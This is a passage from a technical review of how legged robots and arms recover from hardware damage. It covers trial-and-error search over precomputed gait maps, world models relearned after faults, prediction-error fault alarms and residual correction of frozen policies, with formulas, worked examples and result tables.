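The search begins when the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each gait x an expected speed μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and assumes that similar gaits have similar errors. At first, μ(x) is simply the simulated speed P(x), and σ(x) is 1 for every gait. After some trials on the real robot,

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p), and σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k,

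where m lists the measured speeds and p the simulated speeds of the same gaits. The vector k contains the similarity of x to each tested gait. The matrix K contains the similarities among the tested gaits, with 0.001 added along its diagonal for measurement noise. The model therefore learns only the difference between simulation and reality. After a single trial, of gait a, the first formula reduces to

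μ(x) = P(x) + k(x,a)/1.001 · (measured speed of a − P(a)).

Similarity depends on the distance d between two gaits' foot-contact shares:

k = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ρ), with ρ = 0.4.

The similarity between two gaits is 1 if they are identical and approaches zero as they become more different. The robot next tries the gait with the highest μ(x) + 0.05σ(x), where μ(x) is the gait's predicted speed and σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, so unfamiliar gaits get a small bonus. It stops when its best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest predicted speed in the map, or after 20 trials.

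### An example with three gaits

Suppose the map contains only gaits A, B and C, and the robot has lost a leg that A and B rely on. The robot tries A first because it has the highest simulated speed, 0.40 metres per second, but reaches only 0.05. The table shows how this trial changes the predictions.

| Gait | Distance from A | Similarity to A | Simulated speed | Prediction after the trial | Score with bonus |
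|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| C | 1 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The prediction for B drops by about three quarters of A's shortfall of 0.35, while the prediction for C hardly changes. The search continues because 0.05 is far below 90% of 0.28. The robot tries C next and reaches 0.26. No remaining prediction is higher, so it stops after two trials without testing B.

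### Results on the hexapod and the arm

Cully and colleagues tested the real hexapod 40 times in each of six conditions, using eight separately generated maps. The table compares the median speed after the search with that of a standard hand-designed gait, in metres per second.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
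| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot took a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds to adapt, though some runs took more than two minutes. It recovered 53% to 75% of its undamaged speed. The hand-designed gait is a weak comparison because it could not adapt, but it shows how much speed the damaged robot lost when it kept walking as before.

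They also tested a flat arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. Its map contained more than 11,000 postures, classified by where they put the gripper. In 14 conditions, joints were stuck at 45 degrees, permanently offset by 45 degrees, or a combination of the two. In 12 of these conditions, the gripper came within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in all 15 runs, taking a median of fewer than 11 trials.

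### The contribution of the map

Cully and colleagues disabled parts of their method in simulation to find out which mattered most. They tested the hexapod with each of its six legs removed in turn and pooled the results. Bayesian optimisation is the kind of search described above, and policy gradient improves one gait through small changes. The figures are median speeds in metres per second.

| Method | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
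|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the map, without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation over all 36 settings | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient over all 36 settings | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Having a collection of good gaits mattered most. Trying 17 of them at random and keeping the fastest gave about 80% of the full method's speed. The simulated speeds helped too, raising the result of Bayesian optimisation from 0.20 to 0.26. These tests used simulated robots, so they don't measure how much the simulated speeds help when the simulator is inaccurate.

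### Why the search tolerates wrong predictions

The simulation apparently overestimated speed even for the undamaged robot. The best gait in a map reached about 0.40 metres per second in simulation, but the real robot settled on gaits with a median speed of 0.32.

The search can work without accurate speeds as long as some highly ranked gaits still work and the damage affects similar gaits similarly. If damage slowed every gait by half, the ranking would stay the same, though the robot would waste some trials on gaits that were slower than predicted. Losing a leg does change the ranking, but gaits that barely use that leg should perform much as they did before. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, call this the transferability hypothesis. The hexapod's behaviour was consistent with it. In one example with a missing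 middle leg, the remaining fast gaits were among those that used that leg least.

The parameter ρ sets how far the robot generalises from one trial. A trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10% of the map at ρ = 0.4 and 80% at ρ = 0.8. A higher ρ ends the search sooner, but the robot may reject good gaits because a rather different one failed. In simulation, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.8 lowered the median speed from 0.25 to 0.22.

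Trials on the real robot also correct the map's errors, mainly its overestimates. In the three-gait example, suppose C would still reach 0.26 but the map predicts only 0.10. After A fails, B has the higher score, so the robot tries B and reaches 0.11. That is above 90% of every remaining prediction, so the search stops without trying C. Damage usually slows a gait down, so most errors are overestimates, which probably helps explain why the method works as well as it does. A frozen retrieval network has no such safeguard, because its outputs are used to train the flow network without first being tested on the damaged arm.

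### Damage that leaves no good option

In the two hardest arm conditions, the gripper reached the bin in only 60% and 80% of runs. In one of them, median accuracy was worse than with ordinary Bayesian optimisation without a map. According to Cully and colleagues, the map lacked the postures that would have worked because of the way they classified postures. They kept only one posture for each gripper position, so they discarded alternatives that might have suited the damaged arm.

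How the gaits were classified mattered less for the hexapod. In simulation, replacing foot contact with any of ten alternatives lowered the speed reached after 17 trials by at most 17%, and using a random mixture of measurements lowered it by only about 4%.

One remedy is to store more alternatives. In *Hierarchical Quality-Diversity for Online Damage Recovery*, Allard, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2022) divided the hexapod's map into three layers. The top layer combines movements from the middle layer, which combines controllers for individual legs. The middle layer also stores secondary options for use after damage. In a maze test in *Online Damage Recovery for Physical Robots with Hierarchical Quality-Diversity* (2022), a real hexapod adapted to damage faster with this method than with the comparison methods.

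### Learning without returning to the start

Intelligent Trial and Error assumes each trial begins from the same state. In a laboratory, someone can carry the robot back to its starting point, but a robot in a collapsed building has to continue from wherever the last trial left it. If it is facing a wall, it shouldn't test a gait that walks forwards.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues removed this requirement with Reset-free Trial and Error. Their map classifies gaits by where the robot ends up after three seconds, and the Gaussian process corrects the predicted displacement instead of the speed. If a gait meant to go straight now turns the damaged robot right, the robot can use it for right turns. A planner simulates many sequences of gaits, accounting for uncertainty and obstacles. The robot executes the first gait of the best sequence, updates the model and plans again, so it learns while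 continuing its task.

The researchers removed the right middle leg of a real hexapod and sent it to a series of targets 2.8 metres apart. In one arena, the robot needed a median of 13 three-second movements per target when it planned with the corrected map, compared with 28 with the uncorrected map. In the other, it needed 18 instead of 25. Each result comes from five runs. In simulation on flat ground, the corrected map restored 58% to 78% of the intact robot's performance, depending on the damage and the map, while the uncorrected one restored 38% to 67%. A simulated hexapod that tried to learn the effects of all 36 settings from scratch reached no targets in about 600 movements.

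Planning took up to a minute per movement, so 13 movements could take more than ten minutes. The robot also had the locations of the obstacles and an external camera system that tracked its position, neither of which would be available in a collapsed building.

### Maps for several kinds of damage

A map of the intact robot may also be a poor guide to a particular fault. Pautrat, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2017), in *Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Prior Selection for Data-Efficient Direct Policy Search*, therefore built 15 maps for the intact hexapod and 15 for each possible missing leg, 105 in all. Their robot chooses a map and a gait together by maximising

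(expected improvement of the gait) × (likelihood of the measurements so far, given the map).

The expected improvement is the average amount by which the gait is predicted to beat the best result so far. Choosing a map by likelihood alone would work poorly because the first trials often go badly. The most likely map would then be one in which every gait is bad, leaving the robot with nothing promising to try.

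The real hexapod with several maps clearly outperformed one with only a map for an intact robot when a rear leg was missing, a fault that some of the maps covered. It also did better when a rear leg was shortened, which none of the maps covered. Each comparison used five runs of ten trials. In simulation, however, the extra maps gave no advantage when two legs were shortened and no map matched the damage. A map for an intact robot may therefore be good enough for some unforeseen damage.

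Kaushik, Desreumaux and Mouret (2019), in *Adaptive Prior Selection for Repertoire-based Online Adaptation in Robotics*, combined multiple maps with learning that needs no resets. They built 57 maps for different combinations of leg damage and floor friction, and excluded the exact match from each test. In simulation, the robot did about as well as one given a closely matching map from the start. It also beat Reset-free Trial and Error, although that method had to use a randomly chosen map that might have been for the wrong damage. A real hexapod with a blocked leg reached its goal in all eight runs and recovered up to 88% of its intact performance. Adding maps covers more faults but may increase the number of trials the robot needs to find the right one.

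### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer projects have tried to make the map match the robot more closely. *Time to Play* (2025) describes a version of MAP-Elites in which the strength of the simulated motors changes in 100 stages. After each change, the program retests every stored gait and updates the map. This keeps the map accurate for the current motor strength, though it can temporarily reduce the variety of gaits. Using this method after a real fault would require knowing how weak the motors had become.

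*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a robot that learns a collection of skills in the real world and, after damage, searches it with Intelligent Trial and Error. On the real robot, this method did better than DayDreamer, which learns a world model, in every damage condition except failure of the back-right leg. In simulation, it led when an upper-leg joint was damaged, but when whole legs failed it fell behind a method that keeps only near-optimal skills, so variety isn't always worth a loss of quality.

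*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a gait that works in a short trial may deteriorate as the robot keeps using it. Kim first ran gaits repeatedly on simulated damaged hexapods and trained a model to predict the gaits' longer-term performance. After new damage, the robot tests gaits for 0.75 seconds at a time, without resets. It favors gaits with reliable predictions by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error adds a bonus for it. Removing the penalty made the final gaits worse in preliminary tests.

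Across 108 simulated tasks with lost legs, broken lower legs or locked joints, Kim's method scored 0.106 higher on final gait quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, than a search modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error. It scored 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its old gait, so the search did slightly worse than no adaptation. This is probably because the search chose from 24 variants of one gait instead of thousands of different gaits, so the result is weak evidence against Intelligent Trial and Error itself.

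Searching can also lower average gait quality when the damage is mild. With a locked joint, the robot's old gait still worked fairly well. Kim's method found a better one, but average quality over the whole recovery period fell slightly, though within the margin of error. When a leg was lost or broken, the search usually stopped after one trial, and the final gaits remained poor.

A map can also take weeks to compute, so it has to improve recovery enough to justify that time. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) provides a benchmark with simulated soft robots that have unfamiliar bodies and failed actuators. These robots have no map and only nine trials, and they can return to their original gait if they find nothing better. A method with a precomputed map should be able to beat their scores in the same number of trials.

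## World models that are relearned after the body changes

Like a map of gaits, a world model describes the undamaged robot, so it becomes inaccurate after a fault. But each step the robot takes is a new example of how its body responds, so a program can correct the model using data from ordinary operation. Researchers have done this with as little as a fraction of a second of new data and as much as an hour. It works well when only the dynamics have to change, but less well when a frozen value function, reward model or encoder also depends on the old body. Few of the tests on real robots involved broken hardware.

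### Training a model to update quickly

A neural network normally needs many examples before its predictions improve. In *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues trained one that could adapt from less than a second of motion. They used meta-learning, which trains a network so that it can learn quickly later.

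Their network predicts a robot's next state from its current state and action. At each time step, the program corrects the network's parameters θ once, using the last M steps:

θ′ = θ − ψ·∇L(θ),

where L is the average squared prediction error over those steps, ∇L is its gradient and ψ is a step size. During training, the program then measures how well θ′ predicts the next K steps, and adjusts θ to reduce that error.

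Suppose a full command moves a joint by 0.1 radians on half the training robots and by 0.02 on the rest. A network trained the ordinary way would predict the average, 0.06, which is wrong for both groups. A meta-trained network might also start at 0.06, but it is trained so that a single correction moves its prediction most of the way to 0.1 or 0.02.

A planner tries many command sequences in the corrected model, scores them with a known reward formula, and executes the first command of the resulting plan. The program then resets the model's parameters to θ and repeats the process at the next step. This version is called GrBAL. A second version, ReBAL, uses a recurrent network and updates the network's internal memory instead of its parameters.

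Nagabandi and colleagues trained both versions on a simulated half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, with a random joint disabled in each run, and on a four-legged Ant with a random leg crippled. They then tested faults in joints and legs that had always worked during training, and faults that began mid-run. Both versions beat an ordinary model that never updated, and GrBAL generally did better than the other. When the fault began mid-run, an ordinary model that made the same kind of correction without meta-training did worse than the one that never updated. Quick updates can therefore hurt performance if the model was not trained for them.

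The meta-learned models needed the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience, while the model-free methods trained for about two days. The paper describes this as 1,000 times less data, but those times imply a factor of 16 to 32.

The most relevant test used a small, real six-legged "millirobot" with one motor on each side driving that side's three legs. The researchers recorded about 30 minutes of random driving on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf), then removed a leg. GrBAL kept the robot close to its intended path and clearly outperformed both ordinary models, although none of the training data came from a damaged robot. On the three training surfaces, it did about as well as a model that never updated.

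The millirobot had only two motors, so the planner could probably correct much of the drift by changing the speed of one side. A quadruped with 12 separately driven joints would have more to relearn. The millirobot also relied on an external computer and a motion-capture system.

Varied training also helped. On a simulated seven-joint arm, the model trained with the widest range of external forces adapted best, and the one trained with none adapted worst. Three models trained with intermediate ranges did about equally well on a force they hadn't trained on, so the training didn't have to include the exact disturbance.

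Because GrBAL returns to θ at every step, it doesn't accumulate knowledge of a lasting fault. An hour after losing a leg, the robot still relies on a single correction computed from the last M steps. That suits conditions that keep changing, but a robot with a permanent fault has time to learn much more.

### Prediction error as a fault alarm

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a system that detects a change, retrains itself and determines when to stop. It uses DreamerV3, the algorithm from the earlier replay-buffer experiments. An encoder compresses the sensor readings into a short code called the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and other networks predict rewards and values. The policy trains mainly on trajectories that these models generate.

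Once training has finished, the program keeps using the world model to predict the next 15 steps, then compares the predictions with what happened. For each state variable x, the error is

e = (1/15) · Σᵢ |x̂ₜ₊ᵢ − xₜ₊ᵢ|,

and the program averages e over all the variables. It calculates a separate error for the reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average, the alarm goes off. Domberg and Schildbach had examined this use of a trained world model in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025).

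After an alarm, the robot keeps working while DreamerV3 retrains all its components using only transitions recorded after the change. In the replay-buffer experiments, this choice of data generally helped after lasting, severe damage.

Deciding when to stop is harder, because the policy can settle before the world model is accurate, or the other way round. The program therefore checks that several measures have all levelled off:

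- the two prediction errors and the reward;
- the dynamics loss, which measures how well the model predicts the next latent state;
- the size of the advantages, which shows how much better the policy's actions still are than the value function expects;
- the value loss, which measures errors in the predicted returns.

If they never settle, the program gives up. The paper describes these criteria but gives no numerical thresholds, so another team would have to choose its own.

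| Robot | Change | Time until behaviour recovered or stabilised |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Walker | One random joint at half its gear ratio | Under 10,000 steps, or 2 minutes |
| Simulated ANYmal quadruped | Three motors of one hind leg limited to a third of their speed | 5,000 steps on average, or 4 minutes |
| Real model car | Transfer from simulation | 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes |
| Real model car | Socks over the rear wheels | About 10,000 steps, or 8 minutes |

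The Walker results cover ten runs and the ANYmal results nine. The last ANYmal run took 17,000 steps after the fault to meet the stopping criteria. Domberg and Schildbach also show a run that never settled and was stopped by the program. The one-tenth-scale car needed about 40,000 steps to regain the reward it had earned in simulation.

These times are encouraging for relearning a whole model, but the only physical tests changed the surroundings or the tyres' grip. The car also crashed while learning, which would be a greater risk for a walking robot.

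### Missed faults and false alarms

The socks exposed a weakness in the alarm. They cut the car's reward by about 20%, but the average error in its predicted observations hardly rose, because averaging across variables hid a sharp rise in the angular velocity error. The reward error could still reveal the problem, but only on a robot that can measure its reward.

Averaging errors across variables can hide a large error in one of them. If d variables have independent errors of similar size, a jump in one variable's error, measured in standard deviations, is √d times smaller in the average. With 20 variables, a jump of 4.5 standard deviations in one becomes a jump of 1.0 in the average, below the threshold of three.

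Checking each variable separately would catch it but cause more false alarms. If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy robot's error exceeds three standard deviations on about 0.27% of steps, or about once every 18 seconds at 20 steps a second. With 20 separate checks, at least one would exceed that threshold on about 5% of steps. A usable alarm would therefore have to trigger only when a deviation lasts. Domberg and Schildbach do not report a false-alarm rate.

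The alarm would probably also miss slow wear. If a motor weakens over weeks, the running average rises with the error, and the difference between them may never reach the threshold. Comparing the error with a fixed record from the healthy robot would avoid this. But no alarm based on this error can detect a fault that the robot's current motion doesn't reveal, such as the loss of part of a joint's range that the robot isn't using.

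A large prediction error can also come from a faulty sensor on an undamaged robot. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues measured the difference between the latent state a world model predicted and the one its encoder produced after a new sensor reading. In simulated driving and navigation, this difference grew as they added more sensor noise. Their method uses only the subset of sensors that agrees best with the prediction, and it preserved performance better than the comparison methods. Retraining the world model while a sensor is faulty could teach it to predict the noise.

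Zollicoffer and colleagues' remedy of ignoring sensor readings that differ from the model's prediction could be the wrong response to a motor fault. If a knee gives way, accurate readings will differ from the prediction, and ignoring them would hide the fault. A program could try to distinguish motor faults from sensor faults by checking which readings differ. A limp knee should affect the joint sensor, the tilt sensor and the foot contacts in a physically consistent way, while a broken camera affects only the images. Zollicoffer and colleagues kept at least one sensor working in every test and did not test motor faults.

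*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) instead measured how far recent camera images were from normal ones in a frozen encoder's output. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, this method detected more than 95% of cases in which a simulated robot's torso was too heavy, including at weights not used to set up the method. A simpler rule, which assigned each observation to the nearest known group, did much worse with weak motors. When a Walker's motors were at 30% strength, the rule classed 46% of observations as normal, although the average return was only about 60. It also classed 99% of observations on a slippery floor as normal, but those misses did little harm because the Walker still scored 935 there.

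A false alarm that triggers retraining makes a healthy robot perform worse, because retraining discards its old data. A cautious system might slow down first, repeat a few standard movements and retrain only if the errors persist.

### Relearning only the dynamics

Retraining the whole model requires measured rewards and risks overwriting parts that are still correct. SimDist, the method in *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), therefore relearns only the latent dynamics and keeps the encoder, reward model and value function as trained in simulation.

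The simulated data include many mistakes. The program mixes a skilled policy with earlier, less skilled versions and adds bursts of random commands, so the models also learn what stumbling and recovery look like. In simulated peg insertion, the success rate fell from 90% to 10% when the researchers used the same amount of data from the skilled policy alone.

On the real robot, a planner generates candidate command sequences and predicts T steps ahead for each. It scores a sequence by

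score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γ^(T−1)·r̂_(T−1) + γ^T·V(ẑ_T),

where the r̂ are predicted rewards and V(ẑ_T) is the value of the last predicted latent state. The program then compares the predicted latent states with the encoder's output for the real readings and adjusts the dynamics to reduce the squared difference. This requires no rewards from the real robot.

Levy and colleagues tested a Unitree Go2 quadruped on a Teflon-covered slope, with slippery plastic around its feet, and on thick memory foam. They ran 15 trials per task at three speeds.

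| Task | Before relearning | After relearning | Best comparison method | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope | 0 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 35.7 minutes |
| Foam | 5 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 32.1 minutes |

Before relearning, the model predicted a firm foothold on the Teflon. Afterwards it correctly predicted that the foot would slip, and its prediction error on a run not used in training fell by three quarters. On the slope, the best comparison method was a policy copied from simulation with no further training. Two standard fine-tuning methods given the same amount of data never completed the slope.

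SimDist also taught a real arm to insert a peg and to screw a leg into a table, with success rates typically around twice those of the best alternative. The arm practised each task roughly 80 to 120 times.

The researchers also tried unfreezing parts of the model during peg insertion. Unfreezing the encoder made performance collapse completely, because the frozen reward model and value function no longer received the codes they had been trained on. Training the value function on the small amount of real data also made the system forget what it had learned in simulation.

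This is strong evidence for relearning only the dynamics when the ground or the contacts differ from the simulation, but weaker evidence about hardware faults, since none of the robots had a weak motor or a locked joint. A robot with a slippery foot can still stand and walk in much the same postures, even though its steps have different effects, while a limp knee would make some of those postures dangerous.

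### Learning when no reward can be measured

*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez, 2026) applies a similar idea to hardware faults, though only in simulation. A simulator can calculate a reward from the exact position of everything in the scene, but a rover on another planet has no external tracking system and often cannot measure how well it is doing.

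Their method starts with a DreamerV3 model trained for 20 million steps under varying gravity, friction and mass. After a fault, it works as follows:

1. The robot keeps operating, with a little random noise added to its commands, and records its readings.
2. The program updates the dynamics so that the predicted latent state matches the one the encoder computes from each new reading. The encoder's and reward model's parameters stay frozen.
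3. The policy and value function train on trajectories that the updated dynamics generate. The frozen reward model supplies the rewards.

Unlike the one in SimDist, the value function therefore changes along with the dynamics. It learns from many generated trajectories instead of a few real ones.

Orsula and colleagues tested a rover with its front-right wheel locked, a spacecraft that had lost three of its 12 thrusters, and an arm whose screwdriver had a 15° bend in its mounting. Each robot had 60 minutes to adapt, in three runs per task. The original policies failed on all three tasks. The agent that adapted without rewards improved quickly at first, but then became unstable and lost part of its gains, especially with the spacecraft and the screwdriver. An otherwise similar agent that received the true rewards recovered quickly and performed almost as well as one retrained from scratch.

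They suggest that the latent states drifted away from those the reward model was trained on. The structure of DreamerV3 makes this plausible. Its encoder computes the latent state from the current reading and a running summary of the past, which the reward model also uses. That summary comes from the part of the model that keeps changing, so the encoder's output can change even when its parameters are frozen. In SimDist, the encoder computes the target for the dynamics from the current observation alone, so the target stays fixed. This may be why SimDist improved steadily, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

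Stopping at the peak would avoid the decline, but the robot can't easily tell when it has reached the peak. Domberg and Schildbach's stopping rule uses measured rewards. Here the only rewards available are predicted by a model that may be becoming inaccurate, so they could keep rising while real performance falls. A simple independent check, such as whether the rover is still moving in the right direction, might be enough.

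The method also needs far more computing power than space-qualified hardware can provide, because it updates the policy 2,048 times for each step the robot takes. Engineers could perhaps send recordings to Earth and return an updated policy, but the robot would then adapt more slowly.

### Adding a correction to a frozen model

A program can limit drift by leaving the dynamics frozen too and learning a small correction to them. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, call their version ReDRAW. The frozen model gives each possible latent outcome a score u, and a small network adds a correction e that depends on the latent state and action. The corrected probabilities are

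softmax(u + e),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the frozen model gives "firm push-off" a score of 2 and "knee sags" a score of 0, which makes a firm push-off 88% likely. A correction of −4 to its score lowers that to 12%. The old model still supplies the predictions for everything the fault didn't affect.

ReDRAW then trains its policy and value function on trajectories from the corrected model, using the original reward model. Lanier and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks with changes such as wind, an added torque or reversed commands, using 40,000 steps of data from each changed task. Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes helped at first but eventually overfitted, even with the encoder frozen. ReDRAW kept its high returns through 3 million updates.

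Lanier and colleagues also drove a small real robot, the Duckiebot, around a track. When they reversed the robot's commands, ReDRAW was the only method that completed laps with 10,000 steps of real data, about 17 minutes of driving. Reversed commands resemble a wiring fault, so this is one of the few physical tests close to a hardware change. However, the change is unusually regular because the same correction applies everywhere, and they caution that their method may only suit conceptually simple changes.

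Lanier and colleagues' fine-tuning baseline was similar to SimDist, which did not have the same trouble. One likely reason is that SimDist repeatedly collects new data with its current planner, so the robot soon encounters situations where the model is wrong. Lanier and colleagues used a fixed dataset, which in the simulated tasks came from an expert that could already handle the change. A newly damaged robot has no such expert. When the data came from random commands instead, ReDRAW only occasionally adapted well.

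Zhao left the whole model unchanged and corrected the robot's actions. A frozen image encoder identifies the type of change, and a small network trained for that type, called a local expert, adds a correction to the original command. When the encoder's output looks normal, the system adds no correction, which protects the healthy robot's performance.

With the Walker's torso at three or five times its normal mass, the experts raised the return by only 5 to 8 points, from about 26. The gains were statistically clear, but the return was still far below the 900 or more that the robot scored under mild changes. With motors at 30% strength, a dedicated expert lowered the average return by 17 points, from 65, but the drop was not statistically significant. Zhao's explanation is that the weak Walker sometimes failed at once and sometimes did fairly well, so comparing good and bad runs gave little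 information about which actions to change.

The encoder also couldn't reliably tell abnormal conditions apart, so the experts depend on someone defining the types in advance. These results don't rule out local experts for weak motors, but they give little reason to prefer such experts to relearning the dynamics. *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (Stein Brito and McNamee, 2025) also corrects actions, using the world model's predictions as the motion to follow.

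### Which parts can stay frozen

The methods make different choices about what to keep.

| Source | Encoder | Dynamics | Reward | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagabandi and colleagues | None | Corrected at every step | Known formula | None |
| Domberg and Schildbach | Relearned | Relearned | Relearned from measurements | Relearned |
| Levy and colleagues | Frozen | Relearned | Frozen | Frozen |
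| Orsula and colleagues | Parameters frozen | Relearned | Frozen | Relearned on generated trajectories |
| Lanier and colleagues | Frozen | Frozen, with a learned correction | Frozen | Relearned on generated trajectories |

A reward model can stay correct after a fault if the reward depends only on the state and action. If a robot earns 1 point for being upright and loses 0.1 for a large command, a weak knee changes neither number. But many rewards depend on the action's effect. The half-cheetah's reward is mainly the distance it moves during a step, divided by the step's duration. A model that predicts this reward from the state and command alone has implicitly learned the healthy robot's dynamics. If a push used to move the robot 0.02 metres in 0.01 seconds, the model predicts a reward of about 2, even if a weak leg now moves it only 0.005 metres and earns 0.5. The model avoids this error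 if it also receives the next state, as predicted by the relearned dynamics.

A correct reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The reward for SimDist's quadruped includes terms for a standard gait and for keeping the hips near their usual angles. A robot with a dead leg may need to depart from both to walk. These terms have little weight compared with matching the commanded speed, so they probably wouldn't prevent a limp, but they could make it less efficient.

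Freezing the value function is riskier, because its estimates are based on the old dynamics. A planner that looks H steps ahead multiplies the value estimate by γ^H, where γ is the discount factor. If the estimate is wrong by at most ε and everything else is correct, each plan's score is wrong by at most γ^H·ε, and the chosen plan is at most 2γ^H·ε worse than the best one.

SimDist uses a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so an error in the value function keeps 78% of its weight when the planner looks 25 steps ahead. The arm's planner looks only five steps ahead, which leaves 95%. Reducing the weight to 10% would take about 230 steps, or 4.6 seconds for the quadruped, and errors in the predicted motion would build up over that time. A long planning horizon therefore can't explain SimDist's success.

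It works because the planner only has to rank its options correctly. If the old value function overrates every state by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change. A fault that makes only some states bad does change it, as in this example with a limp knee and a 25-step plan:

| Plan | Reward during the plan | Old value of the final state | True value | Score with the old value | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
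| Fast stride ending in a deep crouch | 10 | 40 | 5 | 41 | 14 |
| Careful step ending upright | 8 | 38 | 35 | 38 | 35 |

The planner chooses the crouch even with a perfect dynamics model, because the fall happens after the plan ends. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen value function can limit performance when it stops distinguishing good outcomes from better ones.

Relearning the value function from a few real runs failed in their tests. Training it on trajectories generated by the relearned dynamics model, as Orsula and colleagues and Lanier and colleagues did, seems more promising because it needs no measured rewards if the reward model is still accurate. Adding this step to SimDist and testing it on a robot with a limp knee would show whether it solves the problem.

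An encoder keeps information that was useful in training and may discard the rest. If a healthy robot's left and right motors always ran at similar temperatures, the encoder might discard the difference between them, even though it could reveal a failing motor. Relearned dynamics can't recover information that never reaches the latent state. A fault can also change what a reading means. If the screwdriving arm's model infers the tip's position from the joint angles, then after the mounting bends, the encoder still places the tip as if the mounting were straight. The frozen reward model may then reward a misaligned screwdriver. This could have contributed to the arm's later decline, but it wouldn't explain the decline of the spacecraft, whose fault affected only its thrusters.

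Training the encoder to reconstruct its complete input should make it keep more of the information that could become important after a fault, but it can hurt performance on some tasks. When Levy and colleagues added reconstruction, the simulated quadruped's reward rose slightly, from 22.78 to 23.34, but success at peg insertion fell from 90% to 32%, probably because the encoder also had to store irrelevant details of the camera images. For a robot that relies mainly on joint and tilt sensors, reconstruction may protect against an unforeseen fault with little loss of performance.

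## Frozen policies corrected while the robot runs

After a fault, a robot can keep every pretrained network frozen and learn a small correction to the policy's commands instead of relearning a world model. The old model provides a healthy robot's motion as the target, and the robot learns the correction by comparing its actual motion with that target. In simulation, this works well when motors weaken moderately. It is much less suited to locked joints, and limiting the correction's size doesn't guarantee that the robot stays upright.

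### Adding a limited correction

In residual control, the robot executes

a = π(s) + c,

where π is the frozen policy and c is a correction, usually with a fixed maximum size. Engineers can train the correction in advance by reinforcement learning, or let it adapt on the running robot.

The limit on the correction c determines how serious a fault it can offset. Suppose the policy commands 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the motor has dropped to a fraction k of its strength. Restoring the original torque takes a command of 0.5/k, so c has to be 0.5·(1/k − 1). That is 0.125 at 80% strength and 0.5 at half strength. With a limit of 0.15, the correction can fully offset the drop to 80%, but at half strength it raises the torque only from 50% to 65% of the intended value.

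### A controller modelled on the cerebellum

The cerebellum is a part of the brain that corrects movements while they happen. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, built a controller on similar principles and tested it on simulated robots. On the half-cheetah, which has six joints, it works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the program records the joint angles, velocities and accelerations of a healthy run under the frozen policy.
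2. After deployment, it estimates the phase, meaning how far the robot is through its stride, from one joint's angle and velocity. It then looks up the recorded moment with the nearest phase. If weak motors slow the robot down, the reference slows down with it.
3. For each joint, it calculates the error r = (q̇_ref − q̇) + Λ(q_ref − q), where Λ sets how much the angle counts relative to the velocity.
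4. It converts the current angles and velocities and the reference accelerations, 18 numbers in all, into 2,500 features using fixed random weights. It averages each feature over about 0.03 seconds and over about 0.3 seconds, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, Φ, emphasises recent changes.
5. The correction is c = g·(W_fast + W_slow)·Φ, where g is a gain. The program clips it at 0.15 per joint.

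Because the random weights never change, the program only has to learn the two linear maps W. After each step it adjusts both by

ΔW = η·rΦᵀ / (‖Φ‖ + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε prevents division by zero. The fast weights learn 25 times as quickly as the slow ones but gradually decay, while the slow ones store lasting corrections. Each of four parts of the stride has its own weights. The program ignores small errors, and discards any correction that on balance opposes the policy's command. It can therefore strengthen a push, but it can't simply weaken one.

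The gain follows the reward:

g′ = g + κ·[R̄ < R* − δ] − λg.

The bracket equals 1 while the running average of the reward, R̄, is more than δ below the best value so far, R*, and 0 otherwise. The gain therefore grows only while the reward is low, and decays the rest of the time. A robot that can't measure its reward, such as the rover in the reward-free experiments, couldn't use this rule.

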